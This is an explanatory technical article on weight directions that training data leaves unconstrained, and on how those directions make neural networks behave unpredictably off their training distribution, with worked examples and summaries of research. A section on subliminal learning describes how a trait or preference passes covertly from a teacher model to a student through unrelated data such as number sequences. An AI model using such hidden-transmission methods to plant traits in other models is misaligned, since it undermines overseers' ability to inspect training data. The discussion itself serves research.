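# Unconstrained weight directions and undetermined network behavior off the training distribution

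## What is a weight direction that the training data leaves unconstrained?

An unconstrained weight direction is a change to a neural network's weights that leaves its outputs the same, or nearly the same, on the kinds of input in its training data but changes its output on some other input. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the network's outputs and the targets on the training data, and a change that leaves those outputs the same doesn't affect that difference. Two networks can therefore get identical scores on every test that uses the training distribution and still produce different outputs for a new kind of input.

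A network computes an output f(x; w) from an input x and a list w of N adjustable numbers, the *weights*. The *loss* measures how far the outputs are from the targets, averaged over a *data distribution*, which assigns a probability to each input. The inputs that the distribution can produce form its *support*, and an input is *off-distribution* if it is of a kind that the distribution never or almost never produces. For a fixed distribution, each setting of the weights has one loss, so the loss is a surface, the *loss landscape*, over the N-dimensional space of weights. A *direction* v is a list of N numbers, and moving the weights along it means adding a multiple of v to w. A *solution* is a setting of the weights at or near the bottom of the landscape.

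Much of classical statistics assumes that such directions don't exist. Daniel Murfet, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, explained in Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that the standard theorems assume different parameters always give different models, and that even an infinitesimal change of parameter changes the model. Neural networks violate both assumptions. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators developed over some twenty years, is the branch of statistics that doesn't require them.

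### Two small examples

The smallest useful case is a network with two inputs and two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The target is 2x₁, so a network with weights (2, 0) is correct on every input. The loss is half the mean squared error, ½E[(f(x) − 2x₁)²], where E is the average over the data distribution.

**Example (a).** Suppose x₂ is always 0 in training. The second weight then always multiplies zero, and the loss reduces to ½(w₁ − 2)²E[x₁²]. Training can find w₁ = 2, but the final value of w₂ depends on things other than the data, such as its initial value. On the input (1, 3), the target is 2 and the prediction is 2 + 3w₂. Networks with w₂ = 0, 1 and −1 all have zero training loss, but on this input they output 2, 5 and −1.

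**Example (b).** Suppose instead that x₂ always equals x₁. On the training data the network computes (w₁ + w₂)x₁, so every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits perfectly. The pairs (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all fit, but on the input (1, −1) they predict 2, 0 and −2, where the target is 2. Starting from any of these pairs, changing one weight alone raises the training loss, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves it unchanged. Checking the weights one at a time would therefore miss the unconstrained direction and suggest that the data determines both weights.

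### The test for a direction

Write J(x) for the *output gradient*: the matrix of first derivatives of the network's outputs on x with respect to the weights, at the solution w. A small step of size t along v changes the output on x by about t·J(x)v. So v is an unconstrained direction at w when

- J(x)v = 0 for every x in the support of the training distribution, and
- J(x′)v ≠ 0 for at least one input x′ outside it.

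For the two-weight network, J(x) = (x₁, x₂). In example (a), the direction is v = (0, 1), so J(x)v = x₂, which is 0 on every training input and 3 at the input (1, 3). In example (b), the direction is v = (1, −1), so J(x)v = x₁ − x₂, which is 0 on every training input and 2 at (1, −1).

This is a first-order test. For a model that is linear in its weights, it is valid for steps of any size. In a deep network, J(x) changes as the weights move, so a direction can pass the test at w and still change the training outputs when the step is large. The words "very nearly" in the definition also allow directions for which J(x)v is tiny but nonzero on the support.

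### Curvature

The usual tool for finding flat directions is the *Hessian* H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues give the curvature of the landscape along particular directions, and an eigenvalue near zero marks a flat one. For the loss ½E[‖f(x; w) − y(x)‖²], with y(x) the target, differentiating twice gives

H = E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)] + E[Σₖ (fₖ(x) − yₖ(x)) ∇²fₖ(x)],

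where k runs over the network's outputs. At a perfect fit every error fₖ − yₖ is zero and the second term disappears. The Hessian is then the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x), and the curvature along v is

vᵀHv = E[‖J(x)v‖²].

An average of squares is zero only when every square is zero, except on inputs with total probability zero. So at a perfect fit, a direction meets the first condition of the test exactly when the curvature along it is zero. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) derives the same matrix for squared error. An Alignment Forum post, *information loss greater than basin flatness*, sketches a proof of the corollary that the rank of the Hessian equals the number of linearly independent output gradients.

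Real networks seldom fit their training data perfectly, and without a perfect fit, two networks can have the same loss but different outputs. A change to the weights may improve some answers and worsen others while leaving the average loss the same. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this problem by using a *behavioral loss*, which measures how far the altered network's outputs on the training data are from the original network's. The original network has zero behavioral loss, so the formula above holds regardless of how well that network fits the training data.

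The second condition of the test can't be checked from H, because H is an average over the training distribution only. A direction can have a zero eigenvalue whether moving along it is harmless on all inputs or disastrous on some inputs outside that distribution.

### The local learning coefficient

The function w⁴ has a second derivative of zero at its minimum but still rises on both sides, so zero curvature does not guarantee flatness. Singular learning theory therefore measures flatness by volume. For a given solution, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the solution's by less than ε. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where the exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient* (LLC). A solution with a lower LLC is more *degenerate*, meaning that more of its neighborhood keeps a low loss.

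Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ to the two-weight network vary independently with mean zero and mean square 1. The loss is then ½[(w₁ − 2)² + w₂²]. The region with loss below ε is a disc of area 2πε, so the LLC is 1. In example (a), the region is a strip of width 2√(2ε) around w₁ = 2, parallel to the w₂ axis. Within any fixed range of w₂, its area is proportional to ε^½, so the LLC is ½. In example (b), the strip is diagonal and the LLC is also ½.

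Murfet describes the local learning coefficient (LLC) as half the number of squared terms in the local loss, so a loss with ten weights and eight squared terms has an LLC of 4. Bushnaq and colleagues write this as ½(N − N_free), where N is the number of weights and N_free is the number of degrees of freedom that don't affect the loss. Both versions require the loss to be quadratic in every direction that affects it. For the loss w⁴, the volume of the region where the loss is below ε scales as ε^¼, so the LLC is ¼, although the Hessian's rank at the minimum is 0. In general, half the Hessian's rank is only a lower bound on the LLC.

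### Three causes of flatness

A weight direction can be flat on the training data because of the network's design, because the data omits inputs that would constrain it, or because those inputs are rare or give only a weak signal.

*Symmetry directions* come from the network's design. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Since ReLU(ax) = a·ReLU(x) for any positive a, doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output the same on every input. In a transformer's attention layers, two of the weight matrices affect the output only through their product, so many different pairs of matrices give the same output. Symmetry directions meet the first condition of the test but not the second, because moving the weights along them doesn't change the output on any input.

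Other directions are flat only because of the data. Take a hidden neuron that computes ReLU(x − 5), in a network whose training inputs all lie between 0 and 1. The neuron outputs zero on every training input, so any value of its outgoing weight a gives the same loss. At x = 7 the neuron outputs 2 and contributes 2a to the result, an amount the training data does not determine.

The last cause is *weak exercise*. In a variant of example (a), x₂ equals 1 on one training input in a million and 0 on the rest, and x₁ is an independent coin flip between 1 and −1. The curvature along w₂ is then 10⁻⁶ instead of 0. Setting w₂ = 10 raises the loss by 5 × 10⁻⁵ and moves the prediction at (1, 1) from 2 to 12. In general, if a direction shifts the output by s per unit step on a fraction p of inputs and leaves the rest unchanged, its curvature is ps². A shift of 1 on one input in a million therefore gives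 the same curvature as a shift of 0.001 on every input.

The last two causes both produce unconstrained directions in the sense used here, and a symmetry never does. Published classifications divide the causes a little differently. *From Global to Local* (2025), which tests methods for estimating the LLC, separates symmetries that hold throughout weight space from "local and data-dependent" degeneracies. The second group includes cases that have different effects off the training distribution. If two neurons have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. This is true only at some weight settings, but there it holds for every input, so the direction that changes the outgoing weights but keeps their sum fixed is a symmetry direction at that point. The same group also includes ReLUs that the training data never activates, whose weights can affect the output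 on other inputs.

Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) argue in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* that exact flatness is too narrow an idea for trained networks. They trained small "student" networks of increasing width to imitate a fixed "teacher" network, computed the Hessian of the behavioral loss on the training inputs, and counted how many of its leading directions they needed to recover the student's performance to a set tolerance. Each extra hidden neuron added 21 weights. The count rose by 10.8 directions per neuron while the student was narrower than the teacher, but by only 1.7 beyond that width, at moderate tolerances. Most of the extra directions barely changed the student's behavior on the training inputs. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the count kept growing with width, so the leveling-off is not universal. The flat directions also looked more like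 example (b) than example (a). Methods that delete individual weights or neurons kept more parameters than the count of directions would suggest, which fits with redundancy spread over combinations of weights. The experiment did not test what the neglected directions do on inputs outside the training data.

Weakly exercised directions are also a problem for the LLC. It is defined in the limit as ε goes to zero, where any curvature, even 10⁻⁶, counts as a full constraint, so the modified example (a) has an LLC of 1. Bushnaq and colleagues propose stopping at a chosen loss level instead. They illustrate this with a single weight whose loss is c²w² + w⁴, where c is very small. The two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴. At loss levels well above c⁴, the quartic term dominates and the coefficient is about ¼. At levels well below c⁴, it is ½. They describe how to choose the level as an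 open problem.

### How hidden activations free the weights

In a deep network most weights act on the outputs of earlier neurons, called *activations*, and examples (a) and (b) recur there on a large scale. Bushnaq and colleagues, whose aim was to clear away irrelevant parameters so that people could reverse-engineer networks more easily, worked out how. Let h(x) be the vector of activations in one layer and W the weight matrix that carries them forward, so that the next layer receives Wh(x). Suppose the activations span fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons. Then there is a fixed list of coefficients c for which c·h(x) = 0 on every training input. Choose any vector u with one entry per neuron of the next layer, and add ucᵀ to W:

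(W + ucᵀ)h(x) = Wh(x) + u(c·h(x)) = Wh(x).

Nothing later in the network changes, however large the step. Each such dependence leaves as many directions unconstrained as the next layer has neurons. If a layer of 1,000 neurons has activations that span only 900 dimensions on the data, and it feeds another layer of 1,000, then 100,000 of the million weight directions between them are unconstrained. In example (a), c = (0, 1), and in example (b), c = (1, −1).

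If c·h(x) is not zero for an off-distribution input, the next layer receives an extra u(c·h(x)), where u is whatever the training procedure left there. Bushnaq and colleagues raise this concern and respond by citing weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Weight decay influences which values the free weights take, but the data still does not determine those values.

Exact dependence is rare in practice. More often, some combination of activations is small but not zero, so the data constrains the weights on it only weakly. If a combination has a typical size of 0.001, changing a weight on it by about 1 raises the loss by roughly a millionth.

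A dependence among activations can also come from the network's architecture. Layer normalization, a standard component of transformers, subtracts the mean of the activations before rescaling them, so one combination of its outputs is constant for every input. *Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) reports that this combination varied by about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ in a vision transformer, which is rounding error. If a bias term absorbs the constant, the weights on that combination can change without changing the network's output on any input, which makes this a symmetry of the network.

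A weight direction is also unconstrained when two ReLU neurons are always on or off together on the training data. If their preactivations are p₁ and p₂, we can replace p₁ with p₁ + p₂ and adjust the outgoing weights to subtract the second neuron's output. With p₁ = 3 and p₂ = 2, the altered neurons output 5 and 2, and the subtraction recovers the original 3 and 2. But on an input where only the first neuron is on, such as one with p₁ = 3 and p₂ = −2, the original neurons output 3 and 0, while the altered ones output 1 and 0, and subtracting 0 doesn't correct the difference. Bushnaq and colleagues note that the ordinary rescaling of a single ReLU is the trivial case of this construction, in which a neuron is synchronized with itself. Rescaling one neuron gives a symmetry direction, which leaves the network's output unchanged on every input, while mixing two neurons gives a direction that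 depends on the data.

The Hessian also has directions with zero eigenvalues if the gradients that pass back to a layer from the output span too few dimensions. The loss is less reliably flat along these directions, since higher-order terms can make it rise over a finite step.

### Why the label depends on the distribution

Whether a direction is unconstrained therefore depends on the training data. If the data in example (b) had x₂ = −x₁ instead of x₂ = x₁, the perfect fits would be those with w₁ − w₂ = 2. The free direction would be (1, 1), and the data would constrain (1, −1), which was free before. In example (a), a single training input with x₂ ≠ 0 is enough to give the loss some curvature along w₂.

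A direction can also be unconstrained by the finite training set but constrained by the distribution behind it. Suppose a certain kind of input has probability one in a million and the training set has a million independent examples. The chance that the training set contains no input of that kind is about 37%. If it contains none, the training loss is exactly flat along a direction that affects the network's output only on such inputs, while the expected loss over the distribution still constrains that direction weakly. Murfet describes the geometry of the expected loss, while Bushnaq and colleagues mostly compute with the training loss.

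Shirodkar's paper tests how much can be learned about a weight direction without varying the inputs. It takes a trained network, steps away from the solution along a candidate direction, and records how the sensitivity of the outputs grows. If the sensitivity rises as t^(2(k−1)) with the size t of the step, the direction has a finite *order* k and by itself contributes 1/(2k) to the learning coefficient. If the sensitivity stays at the floor, the paper classes the direction as a symmetry of the architecture. A symmetry along a curved path can imitate k = 2, and only its much smaller effect distinguishes it. The procedure recovered the order that theory predicts for several architectures, for instance k = 3 in a vision transformer with squared-ReLU neurons. The order gives more information than a zero eigenvalue. A direction of finite order looks flat to first order, but a large enough step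 along it changes the outputs on the data, so the data does constrain it, though more weakly than a quadratic would.

The paper adds little about flatness that comes from the data. It measures on inputs from one distribution at a time, and on such inputs a data-dependent direction stays at the floor just as a symmetry does. Shirodkar briefly discusses mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to a few of many sub-networks. An expert can go dead because no input in the corpus is routed to it, and become active again under a different corpus. A deliberately silenced expert gave a flat reading with no order, but the paper had no clean trained example to measure. It does report a similar-looking case in one small transformer, where a normalization gain had collapsed to 3 × 10⁻⁹, so the block after it received practically the same signal for every token. That block's weights are flat because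 of the gain, so a new corpus would not make them active again.

*Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) defines the *batch functional dimension* as the number of independent weight directions that affect the outputs on a given set of inputs, and the *full functional dimension* as the largest value this number reaches over all finite sets of inputs. For the training inputs, the full dimension minus the batch dimension is the number of independent directions that don't affect the outputs on those inputs but do affect the outputs on some others. In examples (a) and (b), this difference is 2 − 1 = 1.

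Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, counted the independent weight directions that change the outputs of ReLU networks trained on MNIST. The maximum count over all inputs stayed close to the total number of parameters, while the counts on training and test inputs fell during training. Rescaling accounts for only one symmetry direction per hidden neuron, a small share of the weights in a wide network, so most of the directions that leave the outputs on the digits unchanged seem to result from the data rather than from this symmetry. The networks are small by current standards. The gap between the maximum count and the count on training inputs also somewhat overstates the number of unconstrained directions, because any finite batch leaves some directions free that the whole distribution would constrain. It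 also gives equal weight to a direction that slightly changes the output on some unusual input and one that reverses it.

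## What sets the weights that the data does not?

The weights' position along the unconstrained directions determines what the network outputs on an off-distribution input, but counting those directions doesn't show where training leaves the weights. That position depends on the initial weights, the optimizer and any penalty on large weights. For linear regression, an exact formula gives the position, and much of the reasoning also applies to deep networks.

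### Linear regression

Suppose a linear model f(x) = w·x has training inputs x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ⁿ⁾ with targets y⁽¹⁾, …, y⁽ⁿ⁾. Gradient descent on half the summed squared error repeats the update

w ← w − η Σᵢ (w·x⁽ⁱ⁾ − y⁽ⁱ⁾) x⁽ⁱ⁾,

where η is the learning rate. Each bracket is a single number, so every step is a weighted sum of training inputs. Let S be the set of all such sums, and split the weights into a part inside S and a part w_⊥ orthogonal to it. No step has a component orthogonal to S, so w_⊥ keeps its initial value however long training runs. Random batches only change which inputs enter the sum, and momentum only adds up earlier steps, so neither of them moves w_⊥.

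If a perfect fit exists and the learning rate is small enough, the part inside S converges to the one vector w* in S that fits the data. Any other perfect fit is w* + u for some u orthogonal to S. Its squared length is ‖w*‖² + ‖u‖², so w* is the shortest perfect fit, the *minimum-norm* solution. Training therefore ends at

w_final = w* + w_⊥(initial).

In the earlier example where the second input is always zero, w₂ therefore stays at its initial value. When the two inputs are always equal and the target is 2x₁, the minimum-norm fit is (1, 1). If training starts from (0.3, −0.5), the part of the initial weights orthogonal to the data is (0.4, −0.4), so training ends at (1.4, 0.6) and the model predicts 0.8 on the input (1, −1). If training starts from zero, it ends at (1, 1) and the model predicts 0. The target for that input is 2, so a zero initialization makes the prediction repeatable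 but not correct.

Unlike plain gradient descent, some optimizers move the weights in directions that the data leaves free. Adam, for example, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. If the only training input is (1, 2), the gradient is proportional to (1, 2), but Adam's first step is the same size for both weights. That step therefore has a component along the free direction (2, −1).

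Gradient descent also barely moves the weights along directions that the data constrains only weakly. For a loss averaged over the data, each step with learning rate η multiplies the error along an eigenvector with curvature μ by 1 − ημ. With a curvature of 10⁻⁶ and a learning rate of 0.1, 99.9% of the initial error remains after 10,000 steps, and halving it takes about 7 million steps.

### Weight decay

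Weight decay adds a penalty ½λ‖w‖² to the loss, so each step also subtracts ηλw. The data has no effect on the free part, which now shrinks at a fixed rate:

w_⊥ ← (1 − ηλ) w_⊥.

With λ = 10⁻⁴ and η = 0.1, the factor is 0.99999. About 90% of the free part remains after 10,000 steps, and about 37% after 100,000. Reducing it to 1% takes about 460,000 steps.

Weight decay competes with the data along weight directions that the data exercises only weakly. Suppose rare inputs contribute a term ½μ(w − a)² to the training loss, where w is a weight, a is the value that minimizes the loss on those inputs, and μ is the curvature. Weight decay adds ½λw², and the sum is smallest at w = μa/(μ + λ). With μ = 10⁻⁶ and λ = 10⁻⁴, the weight settles at about 1% of a. Given enough training steps, weight decay will therefore shrink a weight nearly to zero if it matters only for rare inputs.

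### Noise in curved valleys

In a model that isn't linear in its weights, the set of best fits can curve, and noise from random batches can move the weights along it. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, a post about singular learning theory, simulates stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on loss surfaces with one or two weights and noisy targets. One surface has a valley of minima, flat along its length and quadratic across it, that leads to a more degenerate point. Batch noise pushes the weights up the side of the valley, where the gradient has a component along the valley, and the weights zigzag toward the degenerate point. On another surface, where the loss is flatter than quadratic across the valley, the weights stop near where they first reach it.

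The post's explanation is that batch noise near a minimum is proportional to the curvature, so to leading order it vanishes along flat directions. The derivation covers only models that are linear in their inputs, not ordinary deep networks, but the post cites empirical work that found a similar proportionality in deep networks.

### Networks trained on a subspace

In a network, the first layer acts directly on the inputs, so the argument from linear regression applies to it almost unchanged. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, worked out the consequences. Their network has d inputs and m hidden neurons and computes

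N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x),

where the sign of N(x) is the predicted class. The output weights uᵢ are ±1/√m and stay fixed. Gradient descent trains only the first-layer weights wᵢ, which start as random Gaussian vectors with variance 1/d per coordinate. All the training inputs lie in a linear subspace P, and ℓ is the number of input dimensions orthogonal to it.

The gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is again a weighted sum of training inputs, so it lies in P. The part of wᵢ orthogonal to P stays at its random initial value, and changing it would not affect the output on any input in P. Each neuron therefore contributes ℓ unconstrained directions. These random parts make the network sensitive to changes that move an input out of P. If k neurons are active at an input in P, the gradient of the output with respect to the input has a component orthogonal to P of size at least √(kℓ/2md), with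 probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). With half the neurons active and half the dimensions unused, this bound is about 0.35.

Melamed and colleagues construct a small change to the input that flips the answer, since a large gradient doesn't prove that one exists. When the output is positive, they add up the leftover parts of the neurons with negative output weights, subtract the leftover parts of the neurons with positive output weights, and move the input in the resulting direction. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so each negative neuron responds mostly to its own term in the sum and its activation rises, while the positive neurons' activations don't. The same direction, up to sign, works for every input in P.

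The length of the change is at most 8√2·|N(x)|·(m/k′)·√(d/ℓ), where k′ is the number of active neurons that push against the current answer. If k′ is a quarter of m and ℓ is half of d, this comes to 64|N(x)|. An input with a million coordinates of size about 1 has length 1,000, so if the output there is 1, a change of at most 6.4% of the input's length flips the answer. For an input with 784 coordinates, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the same formula allows a change longer than the input, so the bound is useless.

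The flipping theorem also requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)log(m²d), so the network must be very narrow compared with the number of unused dimensions. With 784 inputs, it can have at most three hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues describe the condition as a limitation of their proof technique, and observed the effect in experiments with deeper networks. Real data also lies only approximately in a subspace. In MNIST, for example, 153 of the 784 dimensions hold 95% of the variance. The data still varies slightly along the remaining dimensions, so the weights on them can move during training. The paper leaves open whether a similar theorem holds for data on a curved surface.

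The paper proves that a smaller initialization and weight decay each reduce the gradient orthogonal to the subspace. Lowering the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1/√d to 1/(d√2) brings this gradient down to at most 1/√d. An input would then have to move by roughly its own length to change the output by 1. Weight decay multiplies the upper bound on the gradient by (1 − ηλ)^T after T steps. With 784 inputs and the decay settings above, the bound takes about 368,000 steps to reach 1/√d. Both results concern the gradient at a point in the subspace, so they don't rule out that a larger change to the input flips the answer.

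### Persistency of excitation

Control engineers had encountered the same problem when estimating a machine's parameters from its behavior. They require *persistency of excitation*, meaning that the signals reaching each unknown parameter keep varying enough to determine its value. If the signals die away too soon, the prediction error can go to zero while the estimate is still wrong.

In *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), Nar and Sastry illustrate this with a linear model whose inputs and targets both shrink by a constant factor after each training step. For example, a single weight might have a correct value of 2 and start at 0, with an initial input of 1, a learning rate of 0.5 and a shrinkage factor of 0.5. The first step halves the error, the second multiplies it by 0.875, the third by about 0.97, and the factors approach 1 so quickly that 42% of the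 error is never removed. The weight stops near 1.16, but the loss still goes to zero because the inputs and targets shrink toward zero.

Nar and Sastry argue that something similar happens inside deep networks. During training, a layer's activations can come to span only a few dimensions, even if the training images vary in many. The next layer's weights along the missing dimensions then stop receiving gradients, which leaves them free, as Bushnaq and colleagues described. Nar and Sastry prove this loss of dimensions for deep linear networks, which have no ReLUs, and cite earlier observations of low-dimensional activations in ordinary networks. Adding training data may therefore not help, because the network may compress the new examples into the same few dimensions.

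The choice of loss also matters. Nar and Sastry trained a small two-layer network from six initializations with squared error and with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The cross-entropy networks consistently placed their decision boundary much closer to the data than the squared-error networks did. The two losses produce different training dynamics, so the data must meet different conditions under each loss for every weight to keep receiving a signal.

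Nar and Sastry base their remedy on a different interpretation of weight decay. In linear regression, penalizing a weight is equivalent to adding a training example in which only that weight's input is nonzero and the target is zero, so weight decay artificially supplies the missing excitation. A weight penalty in a deep network has no such simple equivalent, so they propose a training scheme that aims to keep every layer excited.

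### Predictable behavior far from the data

A network's outputs on unfamiliar inputs can follow a regular pattern even when its weights contain randomness that training did not remove. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that as inputs became less like the training data, outputs tended toward a constant. This constant was usually close to the *optimal constant solution*, the best prediction one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that is the frequency of each class in the training set.

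They tested image and text models on eight datasets with three loss functions, and trained a small separate model to measure how easily the new inputs could be told apart from the training inputs. The easier they were to tell apart, the closer the outputs came to the constant. Models that predict a mean and a variance predicted a larger variance on unfamiliar inputs, as the constant solution would. Outputs shrinking toward zero would explain some of the classification results, but not this increase in variance.

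Kang and colleagues trace the pattern to the later layers, where activations from training inputs lie mostly in the few dimensions on which the weight matrices act strongly. Activations from unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those dimensions and shrink from layer to layer, until the bias terms, which don't depend on the input, dominate the output. In the networks they examined, the biases alone produced an output close to the optimal constant.

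A designer can use this default to make a model cautious. In one experiment, the models predicted the reward for each action, which was +1 for choosing the correct class, −4 for choosing a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class earns −3.5 on average, so a model that falls back on the constant prediction favors abstaining.

The results of Melamed and colleagues don't contradict this, because they concern input changes chosen to flip the answer. Kang and colleagues mostly measured averages over inputs with noise, rotations or a change of style, and they report adversarial inputs as an exception to their pattern.

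On simple regression problems, the outputs can grow without limit instead. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Exactness at Inference*. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the input space into regions and applies one linear formula, plus a constant, in each. The outermost regions extend forever, so the formulas fitted near the edge of the data do too. If a network learns x² on inputs from −3 to 3, its rightmost piece continues as roughly 6x − 9. At x = 6 that gives about 27, where the correct value is 36, and at x = 200 it gives about 1,191 instead of 40,000.

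Other activation functions produce different errors. A network of sigmoid units, which level off in both directions, plateaued near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Fourteen of 15 networks trained with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, grew without bound on both sides. A single GELU unit levels off on one side, but fitting x² normally requires units that face in both directions.

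Rocha and colleagues also find that the continuation is correct only when the target is piecewise linear and every bend in it falls inside the training range. A ReLU network can learn |x| from an interval around zero and extend it with almost no error. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training data that covers only three of them contains no information about the other forty-seven.

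They reconcile their account with that of Kang and colleagues by noting that the two concern different kinds of network. Classifier probabilities can't exceed 1, normalization layers keep activations bounded, and in high dimensions, distant inputs tend to leave only the biases to determine the output. A regression network with few inputs and no normalization has none of these limits. The training loss doesn't enforce the pattern in either case. A neuron that first switches on beyond the training range, like the earlier ReLU(x − 5), can bend the last linear piece without changing the loss.

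### Subliminal learning

Experiments on *subliminal learning* have given the clearest evidence that initial weights can determine untested behavior. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and published their paper in *Nature* in 2026. In their small-network version, a "teacher" and a "student" start with identical weights. Each has ten outputs for the MNIST digits and a few auxiliary outputs. The teacher learns to classify digits. Its auxiliary outputs have no training target and change only because they share hidden layers with the digit outputs. The student then learns to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. After this training, the student can classify digits, even though the training included no digit images, labels or digit outputs from the teacher.

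*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated the experiment with three auxiliary outputs and 100 random seeds. The students averaged 55.28% accuracy on the digits, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem for a single gradient step from shared initial weights. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, rederive the one-step result in terms of the outputs, and in terms of the weights the argument is short. Let g be the gradient of the digit loss at the shared starting point. The teacher's step is Δ = −η_T g, where η_T is its learning rate. If J is the output gradient of the auxiliary outputs on a noise image, the teacher's step shifts those outputs by about JΔ. The student, still at the starting point, reduces its squared distance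 from the shifted outputs by taking the step

s = η_S JᵀJΔ,

where η_S is the student's learning rate. To first order, this changes the student's digit loss by

g·s = −(η_S/η_T) ‖JΔ‖².

The right-hand side is never positive, so the step can't make the student worse at digits, and it makes the student better whenever JΔ isn't zero. The square appears because the teacher and the student have the same J. If the student starts from different weights, its J differs, and most of the gap between the two networks' auxiliary outputs comes from their different initializations rather than from what the teacher learned. The change in the digit loss can then have either sign.

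If JΔ = 0 on every noise image, the teacher's change lies in a direction the student's data leaves unconstrained, and nothing transfers. More generally, the student can recover only the part of Δ in the span of its output gradients, and its weights keep their initial values in the remaining directions, as in linear regression. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, a paper mainly about quantum models, Zhang and Chen (2026) also measured the recoverable share in classical networks. They trained a network on both digits and clothing images, then made a teacher by continuing its training with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. A student that started from the original network was trained to match only the teacher's digit outputs on digit images.

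In a narrow network with one hidden layer, about 11% of the relevant weight change was visible in the digit outputs, and the student swapped the clothing labels 41% as often as the teacher. Wider networks transferred less, and convolutional networks transferred almost nothing. The gap between 11% and 41% suggests that the first-order formula ranks architectures better than it predicts the size of the effect.

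The theorem covers only one step and real training takes thousands, so Kitkana and Arora compared the student's gradient with the digit-classification gradient throughout training. The student's gradient pointed at least slightly toward better digit classification in 78% of steps, but the two gradients were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of only 0.0075. When the researchers removed this small shared component at each step, digit accuracy fell to 10.14%, but the student matched the auxiliary outputs just as well. Students that were equally good at their training task could therefore differ in whether they could read digits, depending on a component of the updates that the task didn't need.

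In language models the effect is more striking but less robust. A teacher model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student model fine-tuned on those numbers also comes to prefer owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of this to a single vector. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal activations in roughly one direction, and fine-tuning on the numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. In the paper's experiments, plain SGD did not produce the effect because a few parameters with very large gradients dominated the updates. Adam, which rescales those gradients, did produce it.

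The preference also transferred only when they trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a correction of limited rank to each weight matrix. Nief, Fu and colleagues found the same in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf as its favorite animal in 8.9% of answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it did so in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in fine-tuning, but in only 12.9% with an empty prompt. These experiments used open models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them.

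Language models may not always need shared initial weights for a preference to transfer from teacher to student. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared weights are necessary, because the student needs the teacher's internal structure to trace a pattern in the numbers back to the preference that produced it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) says that transfer is most consistent between copies of one model, but cites recent work that found transfer between different models when the training questions covered a broad range of topics. In that case, the text itself may carry some of the preference, and a student could learn it without sharing the teacher's weights.

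## Why do equally good models behave differently on new inputs?

Early in an epidemic, two forecasts can fit the same case counts but predict peaks that differ in size by a factor of more than six. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use an epidemic as their first example of *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ elsewhere. Held-out data comes from the training distribution but is set aside for testing.

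Their simulated epidemic divides N people into S susceptible, I infected and R recovered. The number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D,

where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal this difference but not β and D separately.

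Suppose infections grow at 0.2 per day. The pair β = 0.3, D = 10 fits, and so does β = 0.7, D = 2. The later course depends on R₀ = βD, the number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible, which is 3 for the first pair and 1.4 for the second. Infections peak when S/N has fallen to 1/R₀, and the infected share of the population is then

1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀.

The first fit therefore predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 4.5%.

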